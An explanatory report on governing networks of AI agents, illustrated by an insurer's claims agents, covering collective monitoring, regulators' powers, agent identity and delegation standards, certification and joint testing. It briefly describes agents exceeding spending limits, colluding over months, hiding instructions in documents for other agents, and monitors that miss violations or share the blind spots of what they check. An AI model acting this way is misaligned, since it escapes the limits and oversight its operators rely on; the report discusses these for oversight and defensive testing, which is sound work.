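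The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The agents were formulas, not language models, and they did not communicate. The mathematical argument works even for a single agent, because the local check never compares approval rates between groups. The argument mainly shows that a lender can choose the wrong check, and the shared loss signal explains why all the agents drift in the same direction. The monitor also had an unrealistic advantage because it could measure the gap directly and immediately, as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure what the correction would cost a real lender.

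ARIA is a proposed architecture for governing an institution's agents as a group. It would combine written policies, monitoring of collective results, limits on each agent's authority, ways to restrain agents while they run, a process for learning from incidents, and regular practice for the people who oversee them. An agent's authority would range from level 0, where a person reviews every output, to level 4, where people check afterwards. No agent would move up a level automatically, but a breach could move it down immediately.

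One of the monitors compares the group's actual decisions with the expected ones:

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 when they match and 0 when they do not overlap. Suppose the insurer expects its agents to pay 70% of claims, request more evidence for 20% and refer 10% to staff. If they start paying 50% and requesting evidence for 40%, M₂ falls only to about 0.96. An insurer that set its alarm at 0.90 would not be alerted that evidence requests had doubled.

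In a second simulation, M₂ warned of violations a median of 65 steps ahead, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. But the researchers had programmed the agents to change their permitted behaviour before breaking the rules. M₂ would give little or no early warning of a violation not preceded by such a change.

ARIA also assumes that all important actions pass through checkpoints the institution controls. The insurer could arrange that for its own five agents but not for the garages' agents.

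### Medical devices that change or combine

Medical regulators usually approve a device before it goes on sale, which works poorly for software that changes afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it, and how it could affect patients. For example, the maker of a program that reads scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The plan covers only the maker's own product, so it would not help much if another company's agent started sending that product different data.

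In 2018 and 2019 the FDA also created separate categories for glucose sensors, insulin pumps and dosing algorithms that patients can combine with other makers' products. The sensor measures the patient's blood sugar, the algorithm calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it. Each maker has to show that its part meets the requirements for its category and communicates reliably with the others, so the FDA doesn't need a full new application for every combination.

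This works because the parts exchange a few well-defined kinds of data. A quoting agent could qualify in a similar way if it sent only a part number, a price and a date. Setting requirements for agents that negotiate in ordinary language would be much harder, because nobody can list in advance every message they might exchange.

### Aircraft and automated vehicles

For decades, aviation regulators have certified equipment that lets independently operated aircraft coordinate directly with each other. Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If two aircraft get too close, their systems exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Different companies make the equipment, but they follow a common specification, so engineers can test the shared logic in large numbers of simulated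 encounters.

The common specification did not settle what pilots should do when a person's instruction conflicted with the system's. The system instructed a Russian crew to climb over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew followed the controller and descended. A cargo aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now state more clearly that pilots should follow the system. Companies that connect their agents need a similar rule for when an employee's instruction conflicts with what the agents have already agreed.

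Regulators treat automated cars more like individual drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives and requires the vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This approach treats another company's automated car like any other traffic.

This approach can miss problems that arise when many cars behave alike. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Asking remote staff for confirmation is cautious behaviour for a single car, but according to Waymo, many cars did so at about the same time, which caused delays.

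A transport regulator can take a fleet of driverless cars off the road. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state could act quickly because Cruise needed the permits to operate, whereas the company behind a customer's AI agent may not need a permit.

### What the supervisors can demand of the insurer

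The FCA's rules require the insurer to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. A broader rule, the Consumer Duty, requires it to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. The FCA could therefore ask for the insurer's map of its agents and the links between them, the limits on each agent, and evidence that the controls would work during a surge in claims. It could also ask whether some groups of customers wait longer or receive less. The insurer would have to compare results across the whole system to answer that, because each agent might pass its own checks even if the groups' results differ.

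On the map, the head of claims is responsible for the links between the insurer's own agents. The regulators would also want to know which senior manager is formally responsible for those links. Since Brexit, the insurer has needed separate EU authorisation for its Irish business, so the Central Bank of Ireland could ask similar questions and enforce DORA.

The FCA can also detect patterns that no single insurer can. The 200 garages probably repair cars for several insurers, and each insurer sees only the quotes it receives. If quotes rose across the market whenever garages' calendars filled up, the FCA could discover this by collecting data from all the motor insurers. It would probably then have to involve the competition authority, because garages are not financial firms.

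The regulators can reach the garages mainly through the insurer's contracts. Under UK rules, outsourcing means having another company do something the insurer would otherwise do itself. An ordinary repair probably doesn't count, since the insurer is buying a service. But if the contract lets a garage's agent approve repairs of up to £1,500 on the insurer's behalf, the garage is making claims decisions, and the insurer remains responsible for them. If the PRA considered the arrangement important, the contract would have to give the insurer, its auditors and the regulators access to the relevant records and premises.

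A regulator that found a problem would normally order the insurer to fix it. It could make the insurer withdraw the garage's authority to approve repairs, but it could not fine the garage for breaking the insurer's outsourcing rules. The garage may also know little about how its rented quoting agent works. The insurer's contract would need to require the garage to get records from the software company, and a small garage may lack the bargaining power to get them.

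The regulators' power over a customer's agent depends on the company behind it and what the agent does. A business that negotiates insurance claims for policyholders normally needs the FCA's authorisation, so a company whose agent does the same may need it too. Albu reports that, in the FCA's view, a company can't avoid this requirement by describing itself as a technology provider. Authorisation is less likely to be required for an agent that only fills in the claim form. A driver who runs a free agent on a home computer isn't carrying on a business. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Mills Review considers applying FCA rules to specific financial activities of otherwise unregulated companies.

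Until that happens, the FCA can mostly only require the insurer to deal with these agents sensibly. A complete ban might be hard to justify under the Consumer Duty, since some vulnerable customers may depend on an agent to make a claim. Besides having claimants confirm settlements in person, the insurer should check that the bank account belongs to the claimant. Otherwise, an agent that has misread a number or followed a fraudster's instructions could cause the money to go to a stranger.

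## Standards for agent identity, delegation and communication

An insurer that pays only into the claimant's own account keeps the money from a stranger, but this doesn't show that the claimant authorised the agent that agreed to the settlement. To establish that, the insurer needs an agent identity, which is a verifiable identifier that ties the agent to the party answerable for it, and proof of what that party has allowed the agent to do. Several groups are writing standards for this, mostly by extending older standards for how people and programs log in.

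### Why identity comes first

The OpenID Foundation (2026), a non-profit that writes login standards, told NIST that some insurers' AI agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs therefore don't show whether an agent or a person made a decision.

Suppose an agent using the login of an adjuster named Helen wrongly rejects 400 claims overnight. The log attributes all 400 rejections to Helen, so if a claimant sues, the insurer has no record of whether she or the agent made the decision. The insurer also can't report which other claims the agent handled, because the log doesn't distinguish them from the ones Helen decided herself. And it can't reduce the agent's permissions without also reducing hers.

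NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. An agent presents a credential, such as a cryptographic key, to prove its identity. For convenience, many developers instead use an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request to a service. An API key doesn't prove who sent it and gives broad access to the service, and developers often leave it unprotected in a configuration file or log. Running an agent under an employee's computer account is just as convenient, but it recreates the problem with Helen's login.

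Credentials should also last no longer than the agent. The insurer might start forty intake agents after a hailstorm and shut them down by evening. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, suits this case. A server checks where each program is running and gives it a short-lived identity document, so the insurer can log which of the forty agents read which claim.

Identity only lets the insurer find the responsible party and stop dealing with that agent. An identified agent can still misread a photograph, and a fraudster can register a company and get an identity for its agent.

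### One claim from the policyholder to the garage

Existing standards could handle most of a claim properly. The main one is OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing a password, for example to let an app read their online calendar.

Suppose a policyholder wants her personal agent to handle a claim after a driver backs into her parked car. The agent sends her to the insurer's website, where she logs in herself. The site lists the permissions the agent has requested: filing a claim for this car, uploading photographs and choosing a repair date. The agent won't be able to accept a cash settlement. When she agrees, the insurer's server gives the agent a token, a signed piece of data containing her identifier, the agent's identifier, the permitted actions and an expiry date a week away. Basic OAuth permissions are broad labels such as "claims",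 but the Rich Authorization Requests extension can limit a token to one car and one kind of action.

The agent submits the claim with the token attached. Before the intake agent reads anything, an ordinary program checks that the signature is genuine, that the token hasn't expired and that it covers this action. A basic token works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. The insurer can therefore require DPoP, a standard under which the agent signs each request with a secret key, so that a thief who copies the token but not the key can't use it.

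The insurer's negotiation agent now needs a quote from a garage. It exchanges the policyholder's token at the insurer's own server for a narrower one, which only allows the agent to request one quote for this car from one garage within the next ten minutes. If the agent forwarded the original token, the garage could use it to change her claim. The OAuth standard for token exchange defines how to exchange the tokens but doesn't require the new one to be narrower, so the insurer has to program that rule itself.

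The new token also records the chain of delegation. It lists the policyholder as the person the request concerns, the negotiation agent as the current actor and her personal agent as an earlier one. The garage's system verifies the insurer's signature, checks the expiry time and returns a quote of £1,150. Both companies log the quote with the token's identifier. If the quote is for the wrong car, an investigator can trace the request back through each agent to the policyholder.

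Longer chains are harder to trace. If the garage's agent asks a parts supplier's agent for a price, the garage starts a new exchange under its own rules, and the supplier may never see the insurer's part of the record. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that NIST regards delegation through several agents as an open question. WorkOS tells companies that depend on long chains to "expect to pioneer". Engineers are developing Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authority along a chain and narrow it at each step. But the tokens are meant for systems that share one security policy, and the insurer and its garages don't share one. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* recommends an explicit policy for chained actions in the meantime. The insurer's policy could require a garage to name any outside agent that contributed to a quote.

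### Customers who share their passwords

The transaction above depends on the policyholder's agent using the secure method. Many customers will find it easier to give the agent their password, and the agent's login will then look to the insurer like an ordinary human login. NIST expects this to continue unless the secure method is also easy to use.

In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, industry coalitions point out that websites' bot detectors exist mainly to block automation, not to recognise agents that people have authorised. A website might therefore block an agent that identifies itself and admit one that imitates a person. The coalitions want standards that cryptographically bind each agent to the human who authorised it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on this, but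 in August NIST described the work as in its early phases.

The other driver has no account with the insurer, so they cannot log in to approve an agent. The insurer could email a confirmation link, but this would prove only that a person or an agent can read the driver's email.

Asking policyholders to approve every step isn't a good solution either. NIST warns that they would start approving by reflex, as overloaded reviewers do. Attackers already exploit this reflex by sending someone login requests until the person approves one to make the requests stop. An agent that can ask its user questions could also ask for a password. The insurer would do better to ask the policyholder once for a clear set of permissions, and again only for something serious, such as a settlement.

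### When a spending limit changes

Authority can change while an agent is using it. In the purchasing example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowered its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent had checked the limit only at the start.

Suppose the agent received a token at nine o'clock that lasted all day and allowed purchases of up to $20,000. The buyer corrected the limit at ten, and at eleven the agent agreed to pay $14,000. The token still passes every check because its signature is genuine, it hasn't expired, and $14,000 is below the limit written in it. Rich Authorization Requests can put a machine-readable limit in a token, but they don't update it.

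AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation standard, is best suited to catching this error. Just before the deal closes, the purchasing system sends the buyer's policy server a request to check whether this agent may pay this seller $14,000. The server looks up the current limit and denies the request. AuthZEN standardises the request and the reply so that different vendors' products can work together. But it doesn't specify when to make the request, so a system that checked only at nine o'clock could comply with AuthZEN and still overspend. The marketplace's rules would have to require a check just before each deal closes.

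Shorter-lived tokens would help too. With five-minute tokens, the agent would have needed a new one long before eleven, and the new one would have contained the lower limit. The OpenID Foundation publishes standards called Shared Signals, which a buyer's system can use to notify a seller's system that a token's contents have changed, if the seller has signed up for these notices. Jackson Connell of IBM, whom 葉 quotes, argues for the same general approach, in which systems enforce identity while an agent runs rather than relying on an earlier login.

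If the buyer's $10,000 limit covers all purchases together rather than each one, its policy server has to keep a running total and reserve the money as it approves each purchase. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could both get approval to spend the same money.

The insurer should likewise check the current limit just before its negotiation agent accepts a quote.

### NIST's work on agent standards

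NIST's AI centre, then named CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into three pillars:

- helping industry develop agent standards, and promoting American leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols that communities of developers build and maintain
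- researching agent security and identity.

So far, the initiative has mostly produced consultations. It began with a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on identity, and NIST planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to adoption in particular industries. The concept paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposes a demonstration of how existing standards could work for agents. Its questions are basic ones, such as what information an agent's identity must include and how AI agents differ from other software agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses.

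The demonstration would help the insurer with only a small part of its map. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST plans to cover agents inside a company that controls both them and the systems they use, but not external agents from untrusted sources. That would include the ten links among the insurer's own agents, but not those with garages or customers. There is a case for starting with internal agents, the easier problem, since a company that can't identify its own agents is unlikely to be able to identify other people's. But this leaves no official project for the harder problem of external agents.

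Another criticism, from Attribit ID's *The NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, is that none of the five focus areas in NIST's concept paper covers withdrawing an agent's access when its work ends. This gap matters because an intruder could use a forgotten agent whose credentials still work. NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, says public comments will feed into a draft project description, so the demonstration is still at the planning stage.

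NIST has also started a series of blog posts on agent identity. NIST promised principles for designing identity systems in its August post, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. Neither post creates requirements, and a vendor can't earn a certificate by following them. But a buyer can use the August recommendations to ask vendors whether each agent has its own credential, how soon that credential expires, whether an agent's authority shrinks when it delegates a task, and how often a person will have to approve something.

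In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledges that US federal agencies also have no unified system for establishing the identity of their own agents.

### Who writes which standard

The insurer would need standards from several bodies to cover the path from policyholder to garage. Two protocols handle most of the communication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A program called an MCP server lists the tools it offers, such as a search for free repair slots. The agent chooses a tool, supplies the details it needs and receives the result. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. The negotiation agent might use MCP to read the repair calendar and A2A to ask a garage for a quote.

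MCP and A2A can both work with OAuth, but they leave important decisions to the companies using them. Authorisation is optional in MCP. In A2A, an agent's card lists the login methods it accepts, and the agent's owner decides what a caller may do after logging in. Neither protocol can establish whether a garage's agent has authority to commit the garage to a price.

| Body or protocol | What it specifies | What it omits | Status in late 2026 |
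|---|---|---|---|
| MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation) | How an agent finds and uses tools and data | Who may authorise what | In wide use |
| A2A (Linux Foundation) | How agents find one another, exchange messages and hand over tasks | Proof that an agent can bind its owner | In use, but rarely visible between companies |
| IETF, which writes internet standards | OAuth, token exchange, DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests | A settled method for long chains across companies | These four are finished; Transaction Tokens and WIMSE, on identifying software across systems, were still emerging in August |
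| W3C, which writes web standards | Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials | Which issuers to trust | Finished, but not specific to agents |
| OpenID Foundation | OpenID Connect for logins, AuthZEN and Shared Signals | When a system must check authority again | Finished; a group on AI identity is studying what agents need |
| FIDO Alliance | Passkeys, which let people log in without passwords | A finished way to tie an agent to its user | Passkeys in wide use; agent work at an early stage |
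| ISO/IEC | Common AI terms, including a broad definition of an agent; management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Message formats and delegation | Published |
| IEEE | An older language for messages between agents, from a group called FIPA | Modern proof of authority | Published; few current agents use it |
| ETSI, a European standards body | Baseline security requirements for AI systems | How an agent proves its authority to another company | Published |
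| ITU, the UN's telecoms agency | X.509, a certificate format that ties a cryptographic key to a name | What the named party's agent may do | In wide use, including for secure websites |
| China's agent interconnection standard | Seven parts on connecting agents securely across domains | Whether foreign systems will recognise its identities | Announced by June 2026 |

The finished standards in the table mostly cover logins and certificates in general. They can be used to verify that a message came from a particular garage's system and that its owner allowed certain actions. They have gaps in areas specific to agents, such as long chains of delegation and consumers' agents.

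None of the bodies in the table has defined insurance terms for agents, so these standards wouldn't prevent the confusion over the word "authorised". Insurers and garages would have to agree on a vocabulary themselves, as other industries have done for electronic invoices.

Most of the protocols also offer little help once a deal goes wrong. The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol, a project on legal terms, is meant to fill this gap. 葉 reports that its partners include Google and IBM. The protocol would help the insurer most with garages, whose contracts already contain terms that an agent could look up.

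### Registries, platforms and portable credentials

A company also has to decide which source to trust for another agent's identity. One source is a central registry, where a single operator lists agents and their owners. Another is a platform, such as a large cloud company, which can issue identities to the agents its customers run. A third is a decentralised credential, a signed statement that an agent carries, for example that it may give quotes on behalf of a certain garage. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the statement without going through a central operator.

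| | Central registry | Platform-issued identity | Decentralised credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Potentially everyone, if a law or large buyers require registration | The platform's customers | Anyone with a credential from an issuer that the other side trusts |
| Revocation | The operator changes one entry, which takes effect at the next lookup | Quick on the platform; slower elsewhere if other companies keep old records | The issuer updates a status list, which the other side has to check |
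| Privacy | The operator can see who looks up whom | The platform can see much of what its agents do | The agent can reveal only the necessary facts |
| Dependence on one vendor | High if there is only one operator, though it can be a public body | High, because moving to another platform may mean getting new identities | Lower, but companies still depend on issuers and credential software |

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) already oversees a registry that gives organisations a unique 20-character code, which banks use to identify the parties to financial trades. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) names GLEIF among the organisations working on verifiable trust for agents. Such a code could identify a business behind an agent, such as a garage, but not a private individual, such as a motorist. China's planned unified identity system is more ambitious because it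 is meant to cover all agents. Such a system would make attribution easier, but whoever ran it could learn a great deal about what people delegate to their agents.

Privacy and revocation can conflict. If the insurer asks an issuer about one credential, the issuer learns which agent the insurer is dealing with. W3C's standard for status lists reduces this problem by requiring at least 131,072 entries in each list. The insurer downloads the whole list and looks up the entry itself. But if the insurer reuses the list for a day to avoid repeated downloads, it could accept a credential that the issuer has revoked since the download.

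The choice between OAuth and decentralised credentials remains open. SpruceID, which has a commercial interest in credentials, asked NIST to compare the two approaches for scalability, security and running costs. The proposal is still sensible, because a practical comparison would be more useful than each side's list of advantages. In *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, Astral (2026) accepted NIST's focus on OAuth for companies but wanted decentralised identifiers included too. An agent can also use both methods, by presenting a credential once and receiving a short-lived OAuth token in return.

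The insurer could keep its own small register of its 200 garages. Each entry would contain the garage's name, its agent's public key, a person to call and an expiry date. This would take little work because the insurer already knows the garages. But a garage that worked for ten insurers would have to update ten registers whenever it changed its key, so the insurers might eventually share one.

Customers' agents are harder to verify, because no issuer of agent identities is widely trusted. The insurer could recognise agents from a few large platforms and give them a faster route for simple claims, as long as other claimants could still use the ordinary form. Policyholders who preferred a small supplier's agent would then get slower service, which might gradually push customers toward the large platforms.

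### Choosing between incompatible protocols

Incompatible protocols multiply the work of connecting companies. Suppose ten insurers each want to exchange quotes with the makers of four quoting products. If each insurer agreed on a separate format with each maker, they would have to build 40 connections. With a common format, each company could build one, for a total of 14.

Companies can use a gateway to translate between protocols, but the translation may lose information. A gateway might pass on the price and the car's registration number but drop the record of who authorised the request. An investigator could then trace the request only as far as the gateway.

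New proposals and guidance continue to appear. The company Proof has released x401, a protocol for verifying the party behind an agent, and plans to submit it to a FIDO working group, according to 葉. The Coalition for Secure AI published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) six weeks after NIST's concept paper on the same subject.

Waiting for a formal standard can take a company years, and the standard may not suit the agents that people are using by then. FIPA, the group in the IEEE row of the table, began work in 1996 and in 2002 published a carefully designed set of standards for communication between agents. The IEEE took over the work in 2005. Developers of today's agents mostly ignored these standards and wrote new protocols, partly because language models can handle messages in plain English.

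A group of web developers published the first version of OAuth in 2007, and companies used it before the IETF produced OAuth 2.0 in 2012. MCP and A2A could develop in the same way. But a company that adopts a protocol early risks later versions breaking its connections, or the protocol losing to a rival.

The insurer can make these decisions separately. It can adopt the finished OAuth standards now, because they will probably remain useful whichever agent protocol prevails. It may not need an agent protocol for quotes, since the makers of the four quoting products could probably support a simple web interface with a few fixed fields. A2A would be more useful if the agents had to negotiate over several rounds or if new garages joined every week.

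Whichever protocol it chooses, the insurer should keep its logs and case numbers in its own format, so that changing protocols doesn't make old records unreadable. Its contracts should also specify how much notice each side must give before moving to a new version. It makes sense to delay using long delegation chains and dealing with consumers' agents, since the available methods are unfinished. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, listed delegated authority among the complex long-term questions, and it was still unresolved a year later.

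### Whether companies will write rules that suit them

Google and Anthropic, which created A2A and MCP respectively, also sell AI models and services that use these protocols. Critics can reasonably worry that such companies will write rules that favour their own products, even without excluding competitors. Optional authorisation, for example, makes a protocol easier to adopt but leaves deployers to deal with the security problems. A protocol could also make one company's directory the default place to find agents, giving that company influence over which garages an insurer's agent finds. National interests may also play a part. NIST's announcement of its initiative lists "cementing U.S. dominance" in technology among the aims.

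Supporters of industry protocols reply that the companies building agents know the most about how agents fail. The specifications are public, and open licences let a dissatisfied group publish its own version. Google and Anthropic have moved their protocols to foundations, where no single company owns them. The companies involved compete, so each has a reason to object to a rule that favours a rival.

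Competition between the companies is a weaker safeguard when they share an interest. All the large suppliers of agents would probably like deployers to bear most of the liability, and none of them has much reason to represent the interests of a garage or an injured driver. Moving a protocol to a foundation changes who owns it but doesn't solve this problem, because the people with time to work on it may still be employees of the same companies.

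Formal standards bodies have a similar weakness, because companies employ many of the engineers who take part. Eran Hammer, the lead editor of OAuth 2.0, resigned in 2012 and withdrew his name from the standard, complaining that the needs of large enterprises had taken priority over those of the open web. The standard succeeded anyway, although the IETF has since had to publish extensive advice on using it securely.

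The insurer can best protect itself by not depending on parts of a protocol that only one vendor supports. It can also have some influence on the protocol through a trade association of insurers, which could pay an engineer to attend the working groups and argue for features its members need, such as a delegation record that stays intact after a transfer between companies. Garages and claimants are less likely to be able to afford this, so a regulator or consumer group would have to represent them.

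## Certification, audit and joint testing

With a good identity standard, the insurer can verify which garage sent a quote, but not whether the garage's quoting agent works well. To find that out, it has to test the agent or rely on someone who has. Certifiers and auditors now sell this service for AI, but their certificates cover quite different things, and buyers can easily confuse them.

### Four things a certificate can cover

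The oldest kind of AI certificate covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which it runs its AI. The international standard is ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor checks that the organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its AI regularly. According to the guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), the standard's annex has 38 controls, and the organisation must justify including or omitting each one. A vendor could hold a valid certificate and still sell an assessment agent that can't distinguish a scratch from a bent chassis in photographs, because the auditor examines how the vendor manages its agents, not how accurately they assess damage.

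The EU's conformity assessment covers a product. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules start, a provider will have to show that its system meets them before selling it or putting it into use. For most of the listed uses, including health insurance pricing, providers will assess their own systems. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, will mainly examine some biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already need an outside check. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't replace the assessment because it isn't based on one of the harmonised standards that give a provider the legal presumption of compliance. A motor claims system is probably not high-risk, so the insurer would not need an assessment.

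A single agent can get a certificate under AIUC-1, a private standard that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. The security executive Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard has more than 50 controls. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, explains how the company would assess an agent that might issue unauthorised refunds. An auditor checks that the agent can use only approved payment tools, within set limits, and that it leaves a record of each use. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Sensiba, an audit firm, says that an agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

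A composed system consists of several agents connected as they will be in use. AIUC-1 might cover the insurer's own five agents if the insurer defined them as one system. But none of these schemes certifies the insurer's agents together with the quoting agents of 200 independent garages.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. An insurer whose agents run on one of these developers' models might learn something useful about the model from the audit, but little about how its own agents handle claims.

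The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR, a public register of suppliers' security practices. STAR already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June 2026 the alliance announced that listed companies could also display AIUC-1 certificates (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The register makes certificates easier to find, but the alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, so it is not neutral about that standard.

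| What the assessor examines | Scheme | Who assesses | Who recognises the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification bodies, such as BSI | National accreditors, such as UKAS in the UK and ANAB in the US |
| Product | EU conformity assessment | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body | National authorities, for notified bodies |
| Single agent | AIUC-1 | Auditors inspect controls; AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate | AIUC |
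| Composed system across companies | No established scheme | Whoever the companies choose | Nobody |

A separate standard sets rules for the bodies that certify management systems. They must show that their auditors understand AI and that they manage conflicts of interest, according to iTeh's summary, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. AIUC-1 has no comparable outside accreditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a page advertising its AIUC-1 audits, lists accreditations from ANAB, UKAS and a Dutch body. Those accreditations cover BSI's work on ISO/IEC 42001, but a hurried buyer could wrongly conclude that a national accreditor also oversees AIUC-1 certification.

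### Guidance for testing a group of agents

An assessor who wants to examine a composed system can start with two voluntary frameworks from 2026.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends testing agents both individually and together, and repeating the tests because the same input can produce different actions. It also recommends testing how agents respond when an attacker has compromised one of the others. For example, an assessor could make an insurer's intake agent pass on a false registration number and see whether the payment agent still pays. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January announcement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, adds that IMDA is developing separate guidelines on testing agents.

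The second framework is the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile from the University of California, Berkeley. According to Speeki's *Multi-agent systems*, the profile calls for testing the whole system with the agents' actual instructions and shared infrastructure. Assessors should also give agents contradictory goals, withhold information from some of them and add a faulty or hostile agent. The profile warns that short or game-like tests will probably miss important failures, such as collusion that develops over months.

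The frameworks are better at suggesting tests than at defining what counts as a pass. One assessor might accept a system that overpays one claim in a thousand, while another rejects it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) finds the same problem throughout finance, where firms, vendors and regulators have no common way to describe or compare agents' reliability. The paper adds that US banking regulators made comparison harder in April 2026, when they left agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk.

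The sources also disagree about what evidence to collect. IMDA recommends logging an agent's reasoning at each step. AIUC objects that the reasoning a model displays may not be what produced its action, and prefers records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and results. An assessor can use both, treating the reasoning as a clue to why something went wrong and the records as evidence of what happened.

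### Why certified parts don't make a certified whole

As an illustration, suppose a certifier tests each of the insurer's five agents separately and finds that each handles 99% of claims correctly. If their errors are independent, all five are right on 0.99⁵ of claims, or about 95%. Out of 10,000 claims, at least one agent would make an error on about 490.

That result depends little on whether the agents' errors are independent. The share of claims free of errors would be 99% if all five agents failed on exactly the same claims, and 95% if no two failed on the same claim. It can fall below 95% only if an agent makes more errors in the chain than it did in its own test. This could easily happen, since the certifier may have tested the payment agent on clear requests, not the muddled ones that another agent sometimes sends.

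Independence matters much more when one agent checks another. Suppose the assessment agent gets 500 of the 10,000 claims wrong, and a second agent reviews every assessment. A checker that misses 10% of the errors lets 50 through. One that shares the assessor's blind spots might miss 60% and let 300 through. In general:

errors that get through = assessor's errors × share of those errors that the checker misses

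A certifier who tests the checker alone measures how many errors it misses in a sample the certifier chose. The certificate could correctly state that the checker misses only 10% of ordinary errors, even if it misses 60% of the errors this assessor makes. The insurer needs the second figure, which would not appear on either agent's certificate.

There is good evidence that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong in one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

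Models from the same company agreed more often in both sets. But accurate models tended to share errors even when their companies and designs differed, so buying the checker from another supplier may help less than the insurer expects.

The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured and the 60% miss rate in the claims example are different measures. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so their figure doesn't show how often a second model catches the first one's error. Their multiple-choice questions also differ from repair claims. The insurer would have to test its own checker on its own assessor's errors.

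Taking a majority vote among several models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Giving the weaker models an equal vote probably explains some of the gap.

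*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) found no evaluation framework for correlated failures among all the agents that share a model provider.

### How a joint test works

The insurer can measure the checker's real miss rate by running the checker together with the assessor it will check. A joint test extends this to other companies' agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which introduces a memo based on a 2026 workshop, calls for sandboxes where testers can look for conflict, collusion and hostile influence between agents.

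For the repair network, the insurer would copy its claim file and calendar into a test environment with invented drivers and no access to real money. The makers of the four quoting products would connect test versions of their agents. They could run these on their own servers, so that the insurer saw the quotes but not how the agents produced them. The insurer should also hide each garage's quotes from the others, because the garages compete.

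The companies would have to agree in advance on what counts as a failure. They might decide that a test fails if more than 5% of repair slots go unused because an agent reserved them and never released them. They could then simulate a hailstorm that produces 2,000 claims in two days, and repeat the simulation first with one agent sending wrong prices and then with some messages arriving late.

The insurer can test its system with simulated agents in place of customers' agents, including a careless one that enters the wrong date, a persistent one that keeps refiling a rejected claim, and a hostile one that hides instructions in a document. If any of them obtains a payment it shouldn't, the insurer has found a real fault in its own system, but even if they all fail, a customer's agent that behaves differently might still succeed.

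| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | Basic accuracy and obedience to limits | Errors that depend on another agent |
| The insurer's five agents together | The checker's miss rate on this assessor's errors | Reactions of outside agents |
| A shared environment with the four quoting products | Loops in quotes and bookings, for the tested versions | How each garage will configure its agent, and slow changes over months |
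| Simulated customers' agents | Whether limits hold against chosen behaviour | How common that behaviour is, and what other agents might do |
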